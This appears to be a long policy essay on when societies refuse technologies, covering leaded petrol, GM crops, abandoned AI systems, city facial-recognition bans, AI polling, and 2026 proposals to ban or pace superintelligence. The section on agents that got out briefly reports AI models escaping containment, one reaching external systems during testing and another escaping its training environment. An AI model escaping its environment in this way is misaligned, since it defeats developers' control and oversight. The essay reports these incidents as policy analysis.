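All four refusals concerned something a law could name, but so did the rules on leaded petrol and GM crops. A precise name may therefore help without being enough. The lack of one has clearly hurt the campaign against autonomous weapons, because opponents can say that nobody knows what the ban would cover.

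None of the four refused technologies was in everyday use, although the United States had biological weapons in storage and Austria had paid for its reactor. Leaded petrol had already been on sale for two years, and companies and drivers had reasons to want it back. But American farmers were not yet growing GM crops in 1986, so debating a technology early did not guarantee that anyone would consider refusing it.

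The burden of proof helps to explain the GM cases, in which the technology and many of the companies were the same. In Europe, GM products could not be sold until governments approved them, so a deadlock kept them off the market. In the United States, a deadlock left new crops under existing laws that did not address whether to allow them. The default also differed between Austria, where a tied vote would have kept the reactor off, and the 1926 report, where doubt allowed leaded petrol back on sale. States accepted the ban on blinding lasers even though its supporters had the burden of proof, so that case is an exception.

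Technologies often had strong commercial backing where refusal failed. Of the four refused technologies, only nuclear power had comparable backing, which makes Austria's vote against it the most surprising of these results. Causation may partly run the other way, since companies had little reason to lobby for human cloning when cloning rarely worked in animals.

The ease of checking compliance does not explain why governments banned some technologies and allowed others. Inspectors could easily have tested petrol for lead, and nobody could inspect Soviet weapons laboratories, yet governments allowed leaded petrol and banned biological weapons. Checking matters more to whether a ban works than to whether a government considers one. A taboo preceded the bans on cloning and biological weapons, but Austria rejected nuclear power without a comparable taboo. A ban can also strengthen a taboo, so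 a taboo's strength today is a poor guide to its strength before the ban.

The type of institution does not explain why the cases turned out differently either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced both the ban on blinding lasers and the stalled talks on autonomous weapons, under the same consensus rule. The United States dropped its opposition to the laser ban weeks before the 1995 conference, while Russia maintained its opposition in the autonomous weapons talks in 2026.

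### What seven cases cannot show

Seven cases chosen with their outcomes known cannot show what caused refusal to survive. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only eight historical rows. Several conditions also tend to occur together, such as a product being widely used and having an industry to defend it, so these comparisons cannot show which of them matters.

Including two more cases would make everyday use and commercial interest look much less decisive. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, were profitable, used everywhere and not taboo, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut them. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 although Boeing wanted to build it. Both cases also suggest that people can refuse a technology after a large industry has formed around it, as eventually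 happened with leaded petrol.

Several cells are judgements that depend on knowing the outcome. Someone who did not know how Austria voted might call Austrians' fear of radiation a taboo. The cases are also not independent. European buyers influenced Monsanto's decision on American wheat, and campaigners against autonomous weapons copied a strategy from the ban on blinding lasers.

With those reservations, live facial recognition most resembles GM crops. A law can single it out, companies and police forces gain from it, and the result may depend on which side has to prove its case. In the European Union, police need a national law before they may use it, so they cannot use it if legislators do nothing, whereas in a city whose police already have the software, its use can continue unless someone acts to stop it.

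General-purpose models share nearly every feature that accompanied the decision to allow leaded petrol in 1926, but they are harder to define precisely. A law could define them by the computing power used in training, but developers can reach the same ability with less. Nobody is using future models yet, and the same was true of the technologies in the four refusals, where it mattered. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have the same advantage of timing as the blinding laser protocol, but it would also face the problem of definition that has slowed the talks on autonomous weapons.

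## Is non-deployment missing from AI decisions, or considered and rejected?

Organisations often decide against AI systems, so framing cannot be removing refusal from all AI decisions. For example, a data team drops a model that does not work, a welfare agency switches off a fraud detector after losing in court, or a city council forbids its police to use facial recognition. Where organisations seldom refuse, they may have considered refusing and judged it a bad idea.

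### Systems that organisations drop

Chappidi and Singh studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, press articles, and industry and civil society reports, and sorted the reasons into six categories. They then looked for those reasons in two sets of real cases. The first came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, where 91 of the 2,109 entries in October 2025 described a system that its owner had abandoned. The second was 12 abandoned projects reported in an anonymous survey of 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems.

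| Reason | Example | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Protests by users or staff | 48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law | 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Too little data | 26 | 11 |
| Resource constraints | No money for maintenance | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational dynamics | Managers lose interest | 3 | 8 |

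Each case can have several reasons. The database figures come from the paper's text, and its summary table differs slightly in four rows. The survey figures exclude five systems that went ahead although the respondents thought they should not have.

The two columns differ partly because their sources cover different cases. The database collects controversies, so ethical complaints are bound to dominate, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use. The survey is tiny, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks. Still, without outside scrutiny, teams mostly dropped projects because the work was failing or the organisation had lost interest. Even after a public controversy, the reason given for abandoning a system can be practical. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, of spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned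 only the cost of maintaining it.

Some teams do abandon AI systems, which is a serious objection to the claim that framing removes non-deployment. Six of the 12 teams stopped while they were still defining the problem or collecting data, long before anyone could deploy a system. But most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build, so the question comes up only if someone happens to notice a difficulty. One respondent warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might invent them, and the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Some teams also expected to return to their projects when they had more time or staff, so they had postponed a system without deciding against it.

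Outside pressure accounts for more of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, at least one organisation abandoned the algorithm, usually by choice rather than because a law or court required it. The researchers picked well-documented campaigns from different fields, so these figures do not show how often such campaigns succeed. They also defined abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm, so their cases cannot show how often organisations stop for other reasons.

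Many of these campaigns began late. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, for more than a year before a report told residents about it. Critics had a better chance when owners announced their plans early, as Missouri did with an algorithm for allocating home care. Products abandoned in one place often stayed on sale elsewhere. After Los Angeles police dropped the predictive policing program PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and public records showed contracts with dozens of other cities. All the relevant laws that Johnson and colleagues found banned only the use of a technology, not its development.

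*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The public bodies had already put 31 of these systems to use, had piloted nine, and were still developing or investigating three. The other 18 cases were bans in advance, mostly of facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the software first. Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 decisions, more than any other factor. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26 and legal action to 19.

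All three studies searched for systems that someone had stopped or tried to stop. They show that organisations can refuse AI, but not how often organisations consider refusing it, because nobody has counted the projects that went ahead without anyone considering refusal. Most of the projects in the survey ended before deployment, whereas the publicly documented systems were often already in use. Stopping a system at that stage can mean retraining staff and replacing whatever the system did.

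### Cities that said no

American cities have usually debated a new police technology and then adopted it with promises of oversight. According to the ABA Journal, a law professor who runs a technology policy clinic at Berkeley said facial recognition was the first surveillance technology she had seen communities place under a moratorium.

San Francisco left an unusually full record of its reasons. The Board of Supervisors, the city's council, banned municipal use of facial recognition by eight votes to one. VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) quotes the ordinance's finding that the danger to civil rights outweighs the technology's claimed benefits. Catherine Stefani, the one supervisor opposed, said that amendments had not resolved her concerns about public safety. American City & County's *San Francisco becomes first city to ban municipal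 use of facial recognition* reports that a residents' group, Stop Crime SF, proposed a moratorium instead, and the police estimated that they would need two to four full-time staff to comply with the ordinance. The supervisors therefore had an alternative and an estimate of the burden before them when they voted.

Other cities followed. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first part of 2023. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so the movement was small even at its height.

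Some places reversed their bans after public argument. New Orleans passed one in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens reported that police had been using facial recognition software despite years of denials. Carrier Management (2022) reports that homicides there rose 67% in the two years to early 2022, compared with the previous two years, and that the police superintendent asked the council for a repeal. The council had passed the ban six to one. It then voted four to two to let officers use the software for certain serious crimes with a superior's approval, according to CPO Magazine. The rise in homicides does not show that facial recognition would have solved them, but the council heard an argument about benefits and accepted it.

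Virginia allowed local police to use facial recognition a year after prohibiting it, and its legislators planned to re-examine the new law in 2025. The committee that let leaded petrol back on sale in 1926 had set no date for reconsidering its decision. San Francisco's voters relaxed the rules themselves in March 2024, when 60% backed Proposition E, which made it easier for police to use drones and other surveillance tools, according to a Wired report excerpted by l33tdawg (2024) in *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition*.

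Councils are now having a similar argument about licence plate readers. Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban the cameras in October 2026, and San Diego ended its programme a month later, as reported by De Young (2026) in *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*. The council in Fresno, California, instead changed supplier and kept the technology, as Morano (2026) describes in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*. A vote like Fresno's lets opponents refuse the technology only if rejecting the new contract would leave the city without cameras.

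School districts have refused a much more general technology, generative AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US districts, had announced restrictions on students' use of it. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. Neither stops children from using chatbots at home. Evidence for and against such restrictions was thin. A Stanford review that Education Week described in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

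### Could refusal have lost the argument?

There are good arguments for deployment. If a decision-making body considered them alongside non-deployment and chose to deploy, framing did not remove the option. Readers can judge whether this happened by checking whether the body left a record of weighing non-deployment.

One argument against a ban is that the technology's benefits are too large to give up and the people who would receive them are absent from the debate. Someone the police wrongly arrested after a false match can testify at a hearing, but a woman whose attacker the software would have identified does not know that the ban harmed her. A council that relies on testimony from those who attend may therefore refuse too much. Governing reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that prefers safeguards to bans, also argues that a tool unfit for one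 police department today may suit another or be worth reconsidering later.

If officials considered non-deployment, the record should include a costed alternative. Suppose a police department asks for $300,000 a year for face-matching software and expects it to solve 40 more cases. The same money would pay for three detectives, who would solve 30 more. The software's advantage is ten cases, which the council can weigh against the wrongful arrests it expects. A staff report that mentions only the 40 cases compares the software with doing nothing, but people who oppose the software may want to spend the money on something else.

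Another argument is that AI is too general to ban. Banning a general-purpose model would prevent all its good uses along with the bad ones, while a law listing only the bad uses would omit most of them. Any definition broad enough to cover future systems may also cover spell checkers.

San Francisco ran into a small version of this problem within seven months of banning facial recognition. The ban covered possession as well as use, and the city issues phones with face recognition built in. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), passed 11 to 0, let departments keep such devices if the feature came with the product, they had not bought the product for that feature, they could not delete it, and they did not use it. The supervisors could treat generality as a drafting problem and solve it by focusing on use. The school districts avoided the problem by restricting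 who may use AI and where. A legislature that wanted to stop companies from releasing a general-purpose model would find the problem far harder to solve. To show that it had weighed the idea, it could publish a draft definition, the harmless products that the definition would cover, and the reason why narrower wording failed.

A third argument is that bans do not work. *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (The Markup, 2021) examined 17 bans and found police who said they could still use the technology. Chatbots are also available to anyone with a phone. The strongest version of the argument is that a ban is worse than permission because it drives use into places where nobody keeps records. This seems to have happened in New Orleans. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union,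 which opposes the technology, describes officers who dealt directly with Project NOLA, some of them on their own phones. Project NOLA is a private camera network that has no contract with the police department. The police chief paused its live alerts in April 2025, but emails show officers still sending it photos of suspects that November.

However, the law those officers apparently broke was the more permissive one, which allowed limited investigative use but forbade using the software as a surveillance tool. If police ignore a ban, they may also ignore conditions, so poor compliance counts against safeguards as much as against a ban. A useful record would compare the compliance a body expects under each and consider enforcement, which lawmakers can change. San Francisco's ordinance lets anyone affected by a violation sue if the city does not correct it within 30 days of receiving notice.

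### How much public demand is there?

Polls from 2025 suggest that many people want to stop or slow AI, though the number depends heavily on the question asked. A lack of public support therefore may not explain why an agenda leaves out these options.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people apparently want both safety rules and the lead, but the question did not offer stopping AI development as an option.

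The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, did offer that choice to 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the current course of fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who want a conditional moratorium with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups would disagree if a developer produced convincing proof of safety.

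A January 2025 YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults shows how much wording matters, even with the same respondents. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the poll.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Ban developing AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Ban creating AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
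| Ban developing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

Support is 27 percentage points lower for the last proposal than for the first. The first sounds like a safety rule, but it would also keep a system off the market if its developer could not supply the required proof. Some people who would not vote for a "ban" may therefore accept non-deployment when it is described differently.

Balanced wording also lowers support. In 2023 YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used wording that it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Concern has persisted since then. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 was headlined "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", though people can believe that without supporting a halt.

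None of these questions asked people what they would give up. San Francisco's vote on Proposition E involved a tangible trade-off between surveillance and crime, and most voters chose more surveillance. The polls are therefore good evidence that support for slowing or stopping AI extends far beyond the campaigners who attend hearings, but weaker evidence of how people would vote on a particular system that they or their police already use.

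### Company, city, legislature and treaty talks

Companies often decide not to deploy AI projects that are failing, but they much less often require anyone to consider non-deployment as an option, and outsiders seldom learn the reasons. When a team drops a model because the data are poor, it has considered non-deployment, so the claim that framing removes that option is wrong in such cases. The claim is more plausible for projects that work well, because nothing prompts a team whose model performs as planned to ask whether anyone should use it. This is an inference, since the surveys of abandoned systems include no projects that worked well.

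Cities provide the strongest evidence against the thesis that agenda framing removes non-deployment from debate. Councils have banned facial recognition, rejected bans, repealed them and ended camera contracts, usually in public and with reasons. The exceptions are cities such as New Orleans, where police used the software before telling anyone. Officials there prevented debate through secrecy rather than narrow framing.

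Legislatures have considered refusing particular uses of AI, as the European Union did in Article 5 of the AI Act. Broader refusals receive less consideration. In the United States, members of Congress first introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on facial recognition in 2020. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that they reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and withhold some grants from states that do not pass matching bans. It meets the test's first requirement, an identifiable demand. But a bill that a committee never schedules can die without a vote or a published reason, so its supporters cannot tell whether Congress rejected the proposal or never considered it. Members' opinions on AI in general are a poor guide to their views on this bill, because a member can favour slower development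 and still think this bill is bad.

Non-deployment is on the agenda in the international talks on autonomous weapons. The obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets a few governments block a text that most states want.

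## What brings an excluded option back onto the agenda?

In July 2023 Senator Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development in one sentence. In September 2026 a British MP and two members of the US Congress proposed laws to ban superintelligence, and by the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published terms on which they would slow down. Neither ban has become law, but politicians now have to give reasons against an option they could once ignore. Political scientists have several explanations for how an excluded option returns to the agenda.

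### Streams, venues and shocks

John Kingdon spent the late 1970s asking officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in Washington what they were working on and why. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, perhaps because a statistic changes or a bridge collapses. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, often before anyone has asked for them. In the political stream, elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will support.

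A proposal gets a serious hearing when somebody connects it to a recognized problem and favorable politics. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and he used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who wait for one with a proposal ready. He also separated the agenda from the list of alternatives, because different people tend to control each. Presidents and members of Congress can make a subject urgent, while less visible specialists usually decide which alternatives count as realistic. A government can therefore put AI at the top of its agenda while non-deployment stays off the list of alternatives.

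Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones examined longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), with American nuclear power as one of their cases. After the Second World War a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controlled the subject, and most coverage presented it as progress. Critics later drew attention to safety and took their case to licensing hearings, courts and state regulators. Each new venue drew more attention to the dangers, and that attention brought in more venues. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability followed by sudden change punctuated equilibrium. They add that enthusiastic attention tends to create institutions that promote a technology, while critical attention tends to break them up.

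Some sudden changes follow a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines this as a sudden, uncommon event that causes or could cause harm, and that the public and officials learn about at roughly the same time. Birkland found that such events matter more when an organised group already has a proposal. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safety laws, but no comparable group of advocates existed for hurricanes.

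All these ideas are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, since anyone can identify a policy window after a law has passed. A fairer test includes cases where attention rose but the remedies stayed the same, some of which have involved AI.

### The pause letter and the British government

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no laboratory paused.

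A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new law. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on AI safety, and in November he opened it at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute. In her study of British AI policy, Sarah Cheung found that framing AI as a crisis changed that policy. The framing changed which problems got the government's attention, which Kingdon calls the problem stream, much more than it changed the list of remedies. In a speech that October, Sunak warned of extreme risks but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The new institute was set up to test models, but the government gained no power to stop one.

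The 2023 letter therefore drew attention to a problem without making its own solution respectable, partly because of the solution itself. The letter proposed a pause with a time limit but no condition for lifting it, so Altman's objection that nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended was fair.

### Four summits, four themes

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Non-deployment was thus on a summit's agenda, though each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them.

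The third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India called the fourth meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

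In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the summits were a venue that critics helped to create and enthusiasts then took over. Each host chose the theme, so the people who had wanted a safety summit could not keep the focus on safety. A more charitable explanation is that governments had legitimate reasons to widen the subject. The catastrophes discussed at Bletchley had not happened, and many poorer countries worried more about missing AI's benefits than about its most extreme risks.

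### Better-specified demands

While the summits moved away from safety, campaigners changed their demands. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do or be used for. They offered examples but left governments to choose the lines. That made the call easy to sign, but postponed the disagreements that had defeated the European expert group.

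A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This fixes the weakness that Altman identified, because the prohibition would end when these conditions are met instead of after a set period. The statement would also require developers to justify starting, whereas in 2023 the burden of proof was on the signatories who wanted laboratories to stop.

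### Agents that got out

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal security testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the company's concern to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

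In September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, the company voluntarily paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman later said this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause lasted days, not the months that 30,000 people had earlier asked for, but no laboratory had paused in response to that request. OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier.

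These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and uncommon, but they left nothing comparable to an oil-covered beach, and the company learned of them before the public did. They mattered because several groups already had proposals to attach to them.

OpenAI was one of those groups. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term in the title of an essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. He also wanted international standards on when development should "slow or stop". People can use the same window for very different reasons. Lehane described strong safeguards as part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption of AI requires, so in his account a rule for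 stopping also helps deployment.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said at a New York Times conference in November that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He thought the midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If he is right about the companies, their success in stopping modest rules made a more drastic one easier to propose. Polls had found wide support for slowing AI before any of this, which suggests that the incidents changed what politicians would say more than what the public wanted.

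### Refusing the building

Local councils cannot forbid a company from training a model, but they can refuse land, water or planning permission for the data centre it would use. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre complex whose developer wanted city water. Opponents talked mainly about water and electricity rather than superintelligence.

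Taking a dispute over a data centre to a local council is an example of the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones described. Councils have an advantage that most venues for AI policy lack, because a developer who needs a permit cannot build if the council does nothing. But a refusal applies to only one building. Project Blue's developer continued with a plan for the same site under county rules and without the city's water. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to take the local argument to a national venue by calling for a moratorium on new data centres.

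### A ban in Parliament

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an MP outside the government to make a short case for a new law. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* states that its purposes are to prevent such systems in the United Kingdom and to monitor and restrict AI development. ControlAI is a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense because it had a finished bill ready when the policy window opened.

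Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it left open narrower measures against national security risks.

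The government has answered the demand in public but may never have to defeat it in a vote. Parliament gives private members' bills little time, so they very rarely become law. It scheduled this bill's second reading for 13 November. Sobel argued that the bill would force the government to reckon with the threat, which is a realistic aim for such a bill.

Six days after introducing the ban, Sobel made a milder request as chair of a parliamentary committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes his call for a single AI regulator and for "proportionate" rules that target the greatest risks. Unlike an MP acting alone, the chair of a cross-party committee needs the support of other members. The venue probably explains more of the difference than any change of mind, since the ban covers only superintelligence and the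 regulator would oversee AI in general.

### A ban in Congress

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It combines several forms of non-deployment that earlier proposals had kept apart.

The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders' office, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

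Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to a page from the Office of Senator Sanders, companies would also face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Definitions may cause as much trouble here as in the talks on autonomous weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read broadly, this definition could cover models already on sale, and the ban would then require recalling them.

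The requirement for approval may matter more than the ban. Under that requirement, a model would stay off the market if regulators disagreed about it, as deadlock kept GM crops out of Europe. At present, deadlock in Congress leaves companies free to release what they like.

Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". President Donald Trump said in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which makes a ban sound like surrender. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, which changes Kingdon's political stream. But the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and many Democrats have not endorsed it.

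### Does "pacing" reopen the question?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he once faced the question of whether to work on AI at all. He argues that people used to treat AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, but the chance depends on what developers and governments do, so the question became "how" as well as "whether". He still considers "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

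By the four-part test this is not a nondecision, because Amodei considers the option and rejects it for stated reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The rest of Amodei's case depends on that premise. If the risks can be made very small, a general halt would sacrifice a great deal for little safety, but if they cannot, asking "how" skips the more important question of whether to proceed.

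Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies. He also wants to limit AI that improves its own successors and regulate the pace of frontier development. He would let states go further than Congress in most areas, which would keep open the venues that the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have closed.

One of Amodei's measures is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. A waiting period normally ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, so it only slows development, although Amodei would let an agency extend it substantially. Another measure would let the government block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, when the model presents an unacceptable risk. This is non-deployment applied to one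 model at a time, and it can last indefinitely.

Anthropic has also acted before any law requires it. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research.

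In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. The group expects waiting periods to have a larger effect if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

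| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of very wide ranges from the group's model. The lower row assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, while Lifland is measuring when the danger arrives. Lifland supports much of the proposed law but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

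OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, but the same essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed people, which laboratories could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. It does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. A model can fail at any of these stages, but the first stage begins with a model already in research, so the decision to build it comes before any safeguard.

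The proposals differ most in who would have the power to say no.

| Proposal | What would have to stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence in the United Kingdom | Parliament |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI until rules exist | Congress, then a new department |
| Amodei's principles | Any model whose risk the government finds unacceptable | The government, and until then each company |
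| OpenAI's limits | Any model past an agreed limit without adequate safeguards | Not specified |

"Pacing" therefore brings non-deployment only partly back onto the agenda. Companies now accept in principle that somebody may have to hold back a particular model, which goes well beyond an audit or a notice. They do not accept that the public might reject superintelligence even if developers could show it was controllable. The second condition in the 2025 statement, strong public support, has no equivalent in Amodei's five principles. Altman and Brockman come closer by saying that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they propose no way for it to do so.

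### The case for restraint, and for carrying on

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, distinguishes three things a society needs to develop advanced AI safely. It must make progress on safety, be able to judge risk, and be able to hold back when the first two lag behind. Safety work takes time, so if there is too little time at one stage, the next may be fatal. He argues that anyone who admits this could happen and still rejects restraint in every case has accepted a plan to die if it does.

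Carlsmith thinks the strongest case is for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to stop if better evidence shows that it is necessary. The argument does not show that anyone should stop now, and a government could support building that ability while opposing an immediate pause.

Opponents of a pause have asked what it would be for, or, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it, "pause to do what?" The question is hardest to answer if researchers need advanced models to learn how to control advanced models. OpenAI's plan, as Lehane describes it, is to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and a long halt would interrupt that work. Hendrycks partly answers the question by proposing an indefinite pause on only the largest training runs. Companies could still sell access to existing models while they made them more reliable, closed security holes and helped to protect critical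 infrastructure. It remains unsolved how to design a system that also lets safety research continue and approves further steps, which Carlsmith's essay describes as harder than simply halting progress, or "red-lighting". An international body that approved new models might need to see companies' secrets, which governments would be reluctant to share.

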